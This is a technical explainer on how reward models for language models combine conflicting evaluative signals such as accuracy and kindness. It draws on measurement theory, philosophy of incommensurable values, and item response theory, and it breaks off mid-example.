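# How reward models can express uncertainty when their evaluative signals conflict

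## What does a reward model score, and why do its signals disagree?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, called the reward, meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, use the reward in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes many responses and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In best-of-N sampling, the chatbot writes several responses to one prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

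A video game's rules define its reward, but no such rules exist for a clear explanation or a tactful refusal, so developers fit a model to human judgments and use its output as the reward. In *Lecture 2* of his course on training language models from human feedback, Lambert describes this reward model as compressing complex, subjective judgments into a single score.

### From comparisons to a score

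Reward models are usually trained on comparisons, in which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response explains that air molecules scatter blue light more than longer wavelengths, and the other trails off into "it's basically just physics". The annotator picks the first. Each choice becomes one training example, consisting of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one.

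Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how choices come about. Nearly all reward models borrow theirs from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength and sets the chance that item i beats item j at i's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is e raised to the power of a score r, the formula becomes

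p(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y′)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose one response scores 2 and another scores 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 annotators in 100 would pick the first. A difference of 3 gives 0.95, and equal scores give 0.5.

To train a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a final layer that outputs one number. The model scores both responses in each training example, and training tries to reduce the loss, −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the score. With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the first response and 1.31 if the annotator chose the second, so a surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one.

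Only the difference between scores matters here, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same 0.73 as scores of 2 and 1. So, as Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2*, which presents an NVIDIA dataset of rated responses, a response that scores 4 on one prompt need not be better than one that scores 2 on another, because the training never compared them.

With this formula, a reward model can also express doubt only by giving the two responses similar scores. A prediction near 0.5 can mean that the responses are equally good, that annotators were evenly split, or that the model has seen too little relevant data to tell. Lambert calls Bradley–Terry "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and its limitation here is that the prediction doesn't distinguish between these cases.

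### Where several signals come from

An evaluative signal is any judgment of an output that goes into the reward. Few developers now rely on only one kind of judgment, and they end up with several signals in three common ways.

A reward model can have one output per attribute. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares this design with the single-score model. The single-score model learns from pairs of chosen and rejected responses, while the multi-attribute model learns to predict ratings for attributes such as correctness and verbosity by minimising the squared error on each. Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer2 models work this way, with outputs for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. To train a chatbot, they needed a single score, so they used 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.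 They chose the weights that best separated good responses from bad ones on a benchmark, which is a reasonable engineering choice but not a judgment about how much correctness should count.

*Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model with five outputs: accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to context. Wang, Wu and colleagues object to single scores because a fluent but inaccurate answer and a correct but incomplete one can score about the same for different reasons. The five outputs show those reasons, but the model still ranks responses by the unweighted average of the five.

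The second route is a rubric, a written list of criteria for judging answers to a prompt. An LLM judge, a language model instructed to apply the criteria, marks each one pass or fail. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper on rubrics for medical advice, gives the standard formula, which divides the total weight of the criteria a response meets by the total of the positive weights. Criteria for things to avoid carry negative weights, and the score stays between 0 and 1. A response can therefore make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. For example, a rubric might give 5 points for telling a parent that a baby's fever needs urgent care and 1 point for each of five pieces of general advice. A response that gives all the general advice but doesn't mention urgency scores 0.5, the same as one that gives only the urgent warning.

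Developers can also give the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls this implicit aggregation, as opposed to explicit aggregation, which uses a formula. Implicit aggregation still weights the criteria. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) models an overall verdict as a weighted mixture of all the criteria, with unstated weights.

The third route is to pool labels from many people. For HelpSteer2, at least three annotators rated each response, and two more joined when the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. The team kept the three ratings that agreed most closely. It then dropped the responses on which annotators still differed by more than 2 points, about a tenth of the total.

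However the signals arise, the last step is usually a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₘrₘ,

where each r is one signal's score and each w is its weight. A plain average is the special case in which all the weights are equal. Equal weights look neutral, but *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out that they let several minor points of style outvote factual correctness, and that overlapping criteria earn credit two or three times for the same property. Nor does a weight fix a criterion's influence by itself. As *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) notes, what enters the comparison is the weight times the gap in scores. If accuracy scores run from 0 to 10 while kindness scores bunch between 4 and 6, accuracy will decide most comparisons even at equal weights.

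### Two replies to a patient

A patient might ask a chatbot what a test result means. Reply A is medically correct but brusque, and scores 8 out of 10 for accuracy and 2 for kindness. Reply B is vaguer but warmer, and scores 5 on both. With equal weights, both replies average 5.

A procedure that uses only the total can't distinguish the two replies. The Bradley–Terry formula gives 0.5 for these totals, as it would for two copies of the same reply. Yet only A is a contested output, meaning one on which the signals disagree by more than a small margin. *GD2PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in reinforcement learning. When a response does well on one reward and badly on another, the opposing signals cancel, and the training algorithm can no longer distinguish it from a response on which the rewards agree.

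The tie also depends on weighting accuracy and kindness equally. If accuracy has weight w and kindness has weight 1 − w, reply A scores 2 + 6w and reply B scores 5 for any w. Reply A scores higher at w = 0.6 (5.6 to 5) and lower at w = 0.4 (4.4 to 5).

### Four reasons for an 8 and a 2

Reply A could have received such different marks for at least four reasons, and the numbers alone don't show which apply. A useful reward model would report something different for each.

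The 2 may be noise, perhaps because the rater was tired or read the scale backwards. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) counts lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and plain mistakes as noise, and notes that better instructions or a correction will generally resolve them. In HelpSteer2, agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71 (1 is perfect agreement) after work that included clarifying the guidelines. That work also removed annotators who often disagreed with the others, which raises agreement whether those people were careless or just saw things differently. When the disagreement is noise, a reward model should report a score with a margin of error, which narrows as more ratings come in.

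The kindness signal may instead be measuring the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues give the example of length: longer responses are more helpful on average, so a reward model trained on comparisons alone can come to treat length itself as quality. A kindness scorer could similarly have learned to count apologies and soft phrases, and would then give a plain-spoken but considerate reply a 2 every time. Repeating the measurement makes this worse in one respect, because the margin of error shrinks around the wrong number. The user needs a warning that the score isn't valid for replies of this kind, or a correction based on a better measure.

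People may also disagree with each other. Some patients want the facts straight and don't find that unkind. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorts the causes of disagreement in two preference datasets. Some are errors, but others are prompts with two valid readings or differences of taste in style and format. Reply B's 5 for kindness could be the average of ten ratings of 5, or of five 9s and five 1s. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) warn in *PRISM* that a single score fitted to such data approximates an "average annotator" who may not represent any actual group. When people disagree in this way, the reward model should report the spread of opinion, which some reward models learn directly.

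The remaining possibility is that the scores are correct. Everyone agrees that Reply A is accurate and unkind, but nobody has said how much accuracy makes up for how much unkindness. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two answers to a question about how to get to campus. One names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The other recommends a single option in a dozen words or fewer. The rubric has a criterion for each of these four features but doesn't rank them. With weights of 0.35 on each of the first two and 0.15 on each of the others, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin, and both sets of weights fit the rubric.

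When the trade-off between criteria is missing from the rubric, an honest report gives the separate scores and the weights that would favour each reply. Here, A wins if accuracy counts for more than half, and B wins if it counts for less. The pair is an undetermined comparison as long as both ranges of weights are permissible. Pan and colleagues don't object to a developer choosing equal weights, provided the developer declares the choice as an added premise and doesn't present the verdict as implied by the rubric.

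These causes can of course occur together. A careless rating of a reply on which patients also differ is nothing unusual.

### What more data would settle

Most work on uncertainty in reward models distinguishes epistemic uncertainty from rater disagreement. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of data or knowledge, and more data would reduce it. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing methods of measuring epistemic uncertainty, attributes it to reward models learning from a finite set of comparisons drawn from the vast range of things people can write. Rater disagreement is variation between people's judgments that collecting more data would not remove.

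*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) distinguishes the spread of opinion in a pool of raters from a judge's uncertainty about how those opinions are distributed. A judge that correctly predicts an even split has made no error, even though the raters disagree. For numerical scores, Lail divides the variance of one new rating into three parts: the noise in a single person's ratings, the differences between people, and the uncertainty about the pool's average. Only the last shrinks with more ratings. The first two are hard to separate in practice because, with one rating per person per item, an unusual rating could be a slip or the person's real opinion.

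Reply B's kindness score shows how the parts behave. If half the pool says 9 and half says 1, the average is 5 and the standard deviation is 4. An estimate of the average from four random ratings has a standard error of 2, and one from 100 ratings has a standard error of 0.4. The standard deviation of opinion stays at 4 throughout. (Usage varies. Zhou and colleagues apply "epistemic uncertainty" to the annotators' own half-hearted judgments, which come from ambiguity or lack of expertise.)

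Neither epistemic uncertainty nor rater disagreement captures the lack of a rule for trading one score off against the other. Suppose the model has no epistemic uncertainty about reply A's scores, and every rater gives A the same 8 and the same 2. Both measures are then zero, but the choice between A and B is still open. A reward model that reported only these measures would indicate complete certainty about a comparison that has no answer yet.

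Uncertainty about the weights is sometimes epistemic. If the hospital that runs the chatbot has a settled view on bluntness, someone can remove the doubt by asking, though not by collecting more ratings of accuracy and kindness. If the hospital has never considered the matter, there is no fact to discover and somebody has to decide. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the stronger claim, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, that some values have no common measure, so that for them "there is no right weighting to know". Accuracy and kindness in a medical reply may not be so deep a case, but even then, more ratings can't estimate a decision that nobody has made.

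Overall comparisons make this even less clear, because an annotator who has to choose between A and B applies some private trade-off. With no shared rule for making that trade-off, the votes of many annotators split. The Bradley–Terry model fits a split vote with two nearby scores, just as it would if the replies were equally good or the annotators were guessing.

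## Can the criteria be treated as estimates of a single quantity?

More ratings can't supply a missing trade-off between accuracy and kindness, but a reward model might not need one if the two were estimates of the same quantity. When two thermometers disagree about a patient's temperature, the doctor looks for the faulty one or takes an average, without having to decide how many degrees on one make up for a degree on the other.

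Criteria could relate to overall quality in three ways. They may be effects of a single underlying quality, as a fever and a cough are effects of an infection. They may be ingredients of overall quality, which then depends on the weighting chosen. Or they may be separate values, with no fact about how much of one compensates for a loss of another. Reply A's 8 for accuracy and 2 for kindness mean something different in each case.

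### Effects or ingredients

Psychologists and statisticians have long argued about the same question for intelligence, social class and psychiatric diagnoses. They call a model reflective if it treats the observed scores as effects of an unobserved quantity, and formative if it treats them as components of the quantity. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) illustrates the reflective model with dominance, a trait that makes people more likely to agree with statements such as "I would make a good military leader". Its formative example is socioeconomic status, which researchers compute from income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise changes a person's status rather than resulting from a change in it.

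In symbols, a reflective model gives criterion i the score

xᵢ = λᵢq + eᵢ,

where q is the latent quality, λᵢ (the loading) measures how strongly the criterion responds to it, and eᵢ is an error specific to that criterion. A formative model reverses the direction:

q = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ + z.

In *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, Kruasom (2026) distinguishes two versions of the formative model. In one, the criteria cause q, and z stands for unlisted causes. In the other, called a composite, there is no z and the weighted sum defines q. The weighted sums in reward models are composites. For example, the ratings and weights fully determine HelpSteer2's total, although the ratings may contain errors.

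If accuracy and kindness are effects of one quality, reply A's scores of 8 and 2 contradict each other. If both scores also use the same scale and respond equally to quality, at least one is wrong by 3 points or more, because no number is less than 3 points from both 8 and 2. An estimate of the quality with a margin of error makes sense here. Borsboom and colleagues argue that anyone who talks of estimates and error in this way must accept that the quantity is real. For example, if an intelligence test ranks John above Jane, the ranking can be mistaken only if John and Jane have a true order.

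If accuracy and kindness are components of the total, their scores can differ and both be exactly right. More precise measurement wouldn't bring them closer together. A low correlation between criteria wouldn't count against the total either, and some variety among them is desirable. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses*, a paper on psychiatric classification, calls this formative approach "measurement by fiat" because an analyst or an authority decrees which criteria make up the construct.

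Weights that are chosen rather than estimated can still be bad. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) treats a rubric's weights as a testable claim about importance. For each task, a language model played five experts, who voted on whether each criterion was essential. The paper then compares the votes with the weights. In 10 of 48 rubrics written by human experts, the requirements judged less essential carried more weight. Simulated experts are a weak authority, but the method shows how weights can fail their purpose even when there is no hidden quality for them to match.

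If no fact settles the trade-off, both scores are still correct, as in the formative model. The only difference is that several weightings would fit a hospital's values equally well, and none would be more correct than the others.

Kruasom suggests telling effects from ingredients by imagining that one criterion is dropped and asking what happens to the target. A dominance questionnaire with one question removed is less precise but still measures dominance, whereas dropping income from socioeconomic status changes what the index is about. For a chatbot that talks to patients, a score that ignores kindness seems to measure something different, rather than the same thing less precisely. This is a reason to treat kindness as an ingredient, though it rests on what people mean by a good reply and not on data.

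### What a single quality would predict

Developers can also check scores against the reflective model's prediction that a single dominant factor accounts for the correlations between criteria. The correlation between two criteria should equal the product of their standardised loadings. If accuracy has a loading of 0.8, clarity 0.7 and kindness 0.6, then accuracy and clarity should correlate at 0.56, accuracy and kindness at 0.48, and clarity and kindness at 0.42. The check needs at least four criteria, which give six correlations to fit with four loadings. With only accuracy and kindness, there is one correlation and two unknown loadings, so some pair of loadings will always fit.

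If the criteria estimate a single quantity, they should also be locally independent, meaning statistically unrelated among replies of the same quality. A high accuracy score, for example, should not help predict kindness among those replies. If accuracy and kindness are instead ingredients that add up to quality, then among replies with a total of 10, each extra point of accuracy comes with one point less of kindness, as in replies A and B. But to use this test, a developer needs a measure of quality other than the total.

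The loadings should also stay stable across kinds of prompt, a property called measurement invariance. Suppose kindness tracks quality closely in replies to patients but hardly at all in replies about code. A kindness score of 2 would then be strong evidence of a bad reply to a patient but almost no evidence of a bad reply about code, so applying one formula to both would give misleading estimates. *A widely used corporate digital-transformation index is not fully measurement-invariant* reports a similar failure outside AI, in an index that counts words in six categories. The study leaves open whether the categories are effects or ingredients. It tests invariance because researchers who compare the index across firms, sectors and years assume that the same measurement model applies to all of them.

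Passing these tests wouldn't prove that a single quality exists. Borsboom and colleagues cite a demonstration in which an analyst treated people's coin tosses as answers to test questions, and the data perfectly fitted the Rasch model, a standard single-factor model for tests. They add that a factor model with five continuous personality traits can produce the same averages and correlations as a model with six distinct types of person. *Formative and Reflective Models* argues that a Rasch analysis also can't show whether measurements are effects of a quality or ingredients of it, because the analysis works from associations, which are compatible with either direction of cause.

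Experiments can better distinguish one quantity from several, because the experimenter changes one thing and observes what else changes. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for overclaiming in scientific text, which earlier researchers had treated as one fault. They made small edits that either widened the situations a claim covered or strengthened its commitment, for instance by deleting a hedge, and human annotators decided whether each edit changed the correct verdict. All seven LLM judges they tested changed their verdicts more often for wider scope than for stronger commitment, with an average difference in rate of 0.121. Prompts that demanded accuracy also had opposite effects on the two faults, which a single overclaiming score would hide.

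A developer could make the same kind of edit to reply A by correcting a wrong figure and leaving the tone alone, then score it again. If only the accuracy score rises, accuracy can change without kindness changing, as one would expect of ingredients. If the kindness score rises too, the judge is the likely cause, since the tone is the same.

Developers may also be tempted to remove criteria until the remaining ones correlate. Kruasom describes how researchers start with a broad construct, remove the indicators that correlate weakly with the others, and report the remainder as a reliable scale under the original name. A developer who dropped kindness because it didn't correlate with accuracy, clarity and coverage would get a more internally consistent measure of "quality" that excludes kindness.

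### Why high correlations are weak evidence

A judge who likes a reply in general may give it higher scores on every criterion. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and it can create a common factor in the scores even when the replies have none. Suppose accuracy and kindness are unrelated and vary equally. If the judge adds the same general impression to both scores, and that impression varies as much as each criterion does, then half of the variation in each score comes from the impression, and the two scores correlate at 0.5. A factor analysis would find a real common factor, caused by the judge's impression.

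With one judge, halo and quality are hard to tell apart. When several judges score the same texts, a statistical model can estimate what they agree on, leaving a remainder to examine. Sunkavalli (2026) registered the hypotheses and analysis for *LLM Judges as Raters* before collecting any data, then had 12 LLM judges score 977 practice essays for a Brazilian school exam, each judge scoring every essay three times on five competencies. The model removed the effects of the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. If nothing else linked the five scores, the residuals should have been close to unrelated. Their average correlation was 0.264, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges.

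Whether that is a lot depends on the level among human raters. The registered comparison used human raters of English essays and seemed to put the LLM judges at or above the human level. Sunkavalli then had LLM judges score the same essays and fitted one model to judges and humans together, which reversed the result.

| Comparison | Residual halo, LLM judges | Residual halo, trained human raters |
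|---|---|---|
| Different essays, separate calibration | mean 0.264 (0.15 to 0.49) | 0.00 to 0.07 on one set, 0.26 on another |
| Same English essays, set 7, joint calibration | median 0.19 (0.07 to 0.36) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same English essays, set 8, joint calibration | median 0.37 (0.27 to 0.58) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human ratings were the same in both analyses, but their measured halo rose from at most 0.26 to at least 0.36 because the calibration had changed. The 0.264 figure is therefore not a fixed property of LLM judges, and comparing it with another study's figure would mean little. Sunkavalli considers the comparison with humans unresolved and discloses that the second check came only after the direction of the first result was known.

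In another experiment from the same study, six of the cheaper judges scored each competency in a separate call instead of all five at once, and the median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. The essays were the same, so about half of the excess correlation came from asking for the scores together. For this reason, *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, makes separate calls by default.

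Rao and Callison-Burch also built a set of 100 chatbot conversations, some with deliberate conflicts, such as a reply that is factually wrong but reads naturally. A judge relying on a general impression would misjudge one of the two criteria on such a reply. Their judge, Gemini-3-Flash, matched the reference label for factual accuracy in 87% of conversations, and its naturalness ratings agreed well with the reference (0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement). It evidently separated the criteria to some degree, though these figures also include conversations without a conflict.

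The choice of replies matters as much as the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) examines KR-20, a coefficient that is high when the items on a checklist tend to pass or fail together. Zhu constructed short answers to science questions so that the correct verdict on each of ten items was known in advance, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge them. On the 180 answers with usable output, KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A judge that made no errors would therefore have had nearly the same coefficient, so 0.52 is not a measure of this judge's reliability.

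In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed in completeness. KR-20 rose from 0.01 when all answers had the same expected completeness to 0.68 when they differed widely. A reward model benchmark that mixes excellent replies with hopeless ones will therefore show a strong common factor, because the hopeless ones fail every criterion. That factor may be of little use in choosing between two decent replies such as A and B.

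Errors can also raise the coefficient when they cluster. If Haiku's mistakes had been independent, KR-20 would have averaged 0.470, but they clustered within questions and answers, which brought it back up to 0.522. Zhu applies this to *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, a 2025 paper by Feuer and colleagues that compares the internal consistency of rubric factors across four judges. All four worked on the same benchmark, so differences between sets of replies can't explain the results, but a judge with clustered errors could still look more consistent than a more accurate one. If a judge's criteria collapse into one factor, that may only mean the judge can't distinguish them.

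The case that accuracy and kindness reflect a single latent quality is weak. They can vary separately, and correlations between them have other explanations. The reflective model, which treats scores as effects of one underlying quality, is more plausible for several raters' scores on one criterion, or for near-synonyms such as clarity and coherence. A reward model can reasonably average ten kindness ratings as estimates of one quantity and still treat that average as one of several components of overall quality.

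### Probabilities or weights

Suppose a system maximises 0.5R₁ + 0.5R₂, where R₁ rewards only accuracy and R₂ rewards only kindness. The two coefficients may be weights, meaning that both criteria matter equally, or probabilities, meaning that only one of the rewards is correct but which one is unknown.

As long as the system can't learn more about which reward is correct, it will act the same whether reply A's score of 5 is a weighted total or an expected reward. Other mixtures also have the same average. For example, an even chance of 1.5R₁ − 0.5R₂ and −0.5R₁ + 1.5R₂ gives reply A either 11 or −1, which averages 5. A system that maximises expected reward will behave identically in all these cases, so we can't tell from its choices which one it represents.

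Treating the halves as weights is no longer equivalent to treating them as probabilities when the system can ask the hospital which reward is correct. If they are weights, the question has no answer, and the best available reply is worth 5. If they are probabilities, the system can ask before it replies. It then picks reply A and gets 8 if the answer is accuracy, or picks reply B and gets 5 if the answer is kindness. The average is 6.5, so asking is worth up to 1.5 points of reward.

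Most real cases mix the two. A hospital surely wants both accuracy and kindness, but the developer may be unsure whether it would give accuracy a weight of 0.4 or 0.6. If both are equally likely, the expected weight is 0.5 and replies A and B tie at 5. After asking, the system picks A if the weight is 0.6, scoring 5.6, and B if it is 0.4, scoring 5. The average is 5.3, so asking raises the expected score by only 0.3.

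The report to the user should also differ between the two readings, even when the choice is the same. If the two criteria have known equal weights, reply A's total is 5, with no uncertainty. If there are instead even odds on which of two rival rewards is correct, A's value is either 8 or 2, and reporting only the average of 5 would leave out that uncertainty. The equivalence also assumes that the system maximizes the average. A system designed to avoid the worst outcome would choose reply B under the probability reading, because B is worth 5 whichever reward is correct.

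If the hospital has no policy, and its values don't imply one, even odds on accuracy and kindness would misdescribe the situation as ignorance.

### When no weighting is the right one

People who compare options sometimes say that they can't choose. Eckersley observes in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that AI systems usually take this to mean either that the person doesn't know which option is better or that the options are about equally good. He argues for a third interpretation, that the person is torn between objectives that can't be traded off against each other.

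Eckersley's argument starts from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that differ in who exists and how well they live. Philosophers have found principles that each seem compelling but together rank populations in a circle. One principle ranks a first population at least as high as a second, another ranks the second at least as high as a third, and so on until the last population ranks above the first. No complete ranking can satisfy all of these principles. Eckersley proposes treating such results as evidence of uncertainty in the objective, and he proves how much uncertainty they require.

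One way to represent it is a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others open. At least two steps of the circle must be left open. If only one is, the other steps together imply the reverse of that step.

The alternative is to give each comparison a probability. If three principles require X to beat Y, Y to beat Z, and Z to beat X, every complete ranking violates at least one of them. The three probabilities of violation therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one must be 1/3 or more. For a circle of n + 1 such requirements, the bound is 1/(n + 1). Eckersley notes that this version suits people who think there is a correct but unknown ranking. Only the partial order fits the stronger claim that no correct ranking exists.

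Accuracy and kindness can still be combined under these theorems, because any fixed weighting of the two scores gives a complete ranking without cycles. Eckersley expects similar conflicts among other values, such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, but that is a conjecture. The structure of the argument does carry over to reward models. If people hold several firm principles about good replies and these conflict, training on their comparisons won't remove the conflict, and a single score has to violate one of the principles.

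Carr, in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, gives a more general account of values without precise trade-offs. Philosophers use "choiceworthiness" for how strongly there is reason to choose an option, and Carr allows it to be imprecise. Carr compares imprecise choiceworthiness to the latitude of Chile, which is best given as a range, from 17° to 56° south. Nobody thinks that Chile's true latitude is a hidden number within that range. The formal version uses a set of value functions instead of one, and a comparison is settled only if all of them agree.

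For the two replies, the set might contain every weight on accuracy from 0.4 to 0.6. Reply A's total then runs from 4.4 to 5.6 while B's stays at 5, so neither wins under every weight. The two aren't tied, because if they were, any improvement to A would make it beat B. A slightly warmer version, A′, with 8 for accuracy and 2.5 for kindness, has a total that runs from 4.7 to 5.8, so it still doesn't beat B under every weight. Philosophers call this insensitivity to sweetening. Carr's example is a diner torn between a Taiwanese and an Indian restaurant, who remains torn after the Taiwanese one offers a dollar off.

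The example also shows why a system should report more than a range for each reply. The ranges of A and A′ overlap, so they don't show that A′ is better than A at every weight in the set.

Developers could run the sweetening test on annotators by slightly improving one of two replies they can't choose between and asking them again. If the annotators still can't choose, the original replies weren't simply equal. But the test can't separate imprecise values from ordinary ignorance, because someone who doesn't know which reply is better will also stay undecided after a small improvement. To tell the two apart, developers would have to ask whether any information would resolve the doubt.

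The philosopher Ruth Chang describes a further possibility, parity, in which two options are comparable although neither is better and they aren't equal. She also distinguishes values from the things that have them. Two values are incommensurable if no common unit measures both, but people may still be able to compare options that involve those values. They do so with respect to some "covering consideration", such as what is best for a particular patient.

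One argument about reward models builds on this distinction. A score of 3 for helpfulness and 2 for harmfulness conveys little, because nothing relates the two scales. Yet people easily judge that a refusal is better than instructions for building a bomb. On this view, developers should ask annotators to compare whole replies by something like benefit to humanity, rather than train separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and add up the results.

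Training a reward model on whole comparisons lets the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness vary with the request, which fixed weights don't allow. But a Bradley–Terry model trained this way still gives every reply one number on a common scale. If two replies were on a par, it would give them similar scores, as it would for any other split vote.

### The case for a common scale

A system that doesn't compare magnitudes at all ends up in absurd positions. Carr imagines a moral theory that only ranks options. It puts donating $5,000 to a malaria charity first, donating $4,999 second and bombing a school third, but it can't represent that the gap between second and third is far larger than the gap between first and second. A reward model that only ranked replies within each criterion would have the same problem comparing a lethal dosage error with a slightly curt greeting. Accuracy and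 kindness may lack an exact exchange rate, but any reasonable trade-off treats the dosage error as more serious.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend a common scale for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. In their example, Alice could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows the facts but must choose without knowing how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. By default, MacAskill and colleagues would have her multiply each option's choiceworthiness under each theory by her confidence in that theory, add up the results and pick the option with the highest total.

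The calculation works only if each theory measures how much better one option is than another, and if the theories share a unit. MacAskill and colleagues don't assume that all theories meet these conditions. They sort theories by the information they provide, from incomplete rankings up to scales with a true zero, and depart from the default where an expected value isn't well defined. Ratings may also fail to meet the conditions. If annotators use the kindness scale only to put replies in order, the step from 2 to 5 needn't equal the step from 5 to 8, and averaging kindness with accuracy has no clear meaning.

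It is also not obvious where a shared unit would come from. Carr writes that averaging two theories without one is like averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius. Jacob Ross proposes finding a pair of options on which the theories agree and using the difference between them as the unit. MacAskill compares choiceworthiness to electric charge, where the choice of unit is arbitrary but the charges are real and one can be greater than another. Ted Lockhart rescales the theories so that their best available options all have the same value, and so do their worst.

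The main weakness of Lockhart's method is that adding a useless reply can change how it ranks the others. With only A and B available, A gets 1 for accuracy and 0 for kindness, B gets 0 and 1, and they tie at an average of 0.5. Now add a reply C whose raw scores are 0 for accuracy and 5 for kindness. The accuracy scale now runs from 0 to 8, so B's accuracy becomes 5/8, or about 0.63, and its average rises to 0.81. A stays at 0.5, so B now wins even though neither reply has changed.

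The analogy is also limited. Confidence in a moral theory is a probability because at most one such theory is correct, whereas accuracy and kindness can both matter. MacAskill and colleagues' method therefore applies to doubt about which weighting the hospital endorses, but not to the weighting itself.

A more practical argument for a common scale is that a system that has to act reveals a trade-off anyway. If it uses a weighted sum and sends reply A to the patient, its weight on accuracy is at least 0.5. If it also prefers B to a reply that scores 7 for accuracy and 2 for kindness, the weight is at most 0.6. Enough choices can narrow each weight to a small range. Rao and Callison-Burch inferred weights in this way for a set of chemistry exams that had overall marks but no stated weights for the 27 criteria. A regression on the marks recovered weights close to whole numbers, and for three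 of the four questions these explained at least 98.5% of the variation in marks.

Those graders were evidently applying fixed weights, so there were weights to infer from their choices. But if a system tosses a coin between A and B, the result reveals no weights, and if a system is inconsistent, no set of weights will fit its choices exactly. A system also doesn't always have to pick a reply. Eckersley's options for an agent that is torn include asking for human supervision, looking harder for a clearly better action, and doing nothing. These options have drawbacks too, because the patient is waiting, and a system that asks too often prolongs that wait for the sake of caution.

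The argument from action shows that a deployed system can't stay neutral between accuracy and kindness, but not that the trade-off existed before the system acted. Carr lists several decision rules for imprecise values. There is no consensus on which is correct, and they disagree even when there are only two replies to choose from. With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, a rule that permits any option that is best under some weighting allows both replies. A rule that maximises the worst case picks B, whose total is never below 5, and one that maximises the best case picks A, whose total can reach 5.6. All three rules use the same scores and the same range of weights. If the system sends reply B because its developer chose the worst-case rule, that choice reflects the developer's attitude to bad outcomes, and it would be wrong to infer from it that kindness matters more than accuracy.

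## If they measure one quality, how should they be combined?

If several criteria estimate a single quality, the right weight for each verdict is a statistical question, because it depends on how informative the verdict is about that quality.

### Treating a rubric as an exam

Examiners face the same problem when they turn a pattern of right and wrong answers into one ability score. Item response theory, the standard statistical approach in educational testing, models the chance that a student of a given ability gets each question right. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) apply it to rubrics, treating the reply as the student and each criterion as a question. They call the result Rubric Response Theory (RRT).

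Each reply has an unknown quality z. Each criterion j has a difficulty bⱼ and a discrimination aⱼ, and the chance that the reply passes it is

P(pass) = F(aⱼ(z − bⱼ)),

where F is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. A reply whose quality equals the difficulty therefore has an even chance of passing. Discrimination is how sharply the chance rises around that point. With the normal curve that Yazdani and colleagues use for F, a reply one unit above the difficulty passes with probability 0.84 if a = 1 and 0.98 if a = 2.

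RRT also assumes that the verdicts are independent once z is known, so the probability of a whole pattern of passes and failures is the product of the separate probabilities. Before seeing any verdicts, it assumes that quality follows a bell curve centred on zero. The reward is the most probable z given the verdicts, which is the value that maximises

(sum of the logs of the verdicts' probabilities) − z²/2

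when the bell curve has a variance of 1.

The values of a and b are unknown for a new rubric, so a neural network predicts them from the text of the prompt and the criterion. Training alternates between estimating each reply's quality with the network fixed and adjusting the network so that its predictions fit the verdicts better. This continues as the chatbot learns, because a criterion that was hard at first may become easy later.

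### Two replies with the same number of passes

Suppose a rubric for the patient's question has three criteria, all with a = 1. Stating the test result correctly is easy (b = −1), explaining what it means is of medium difficulty (b = 0), and acknowledging the patient's worry is hard (b = 1). Reply D states the result correctly and explains it but ignores the worry. Reply E explains the result and acknowledges the worry but states the result incorrectly. Both replies pass two of the three criteria, so both score 0.67 if the criteria carry equal points.

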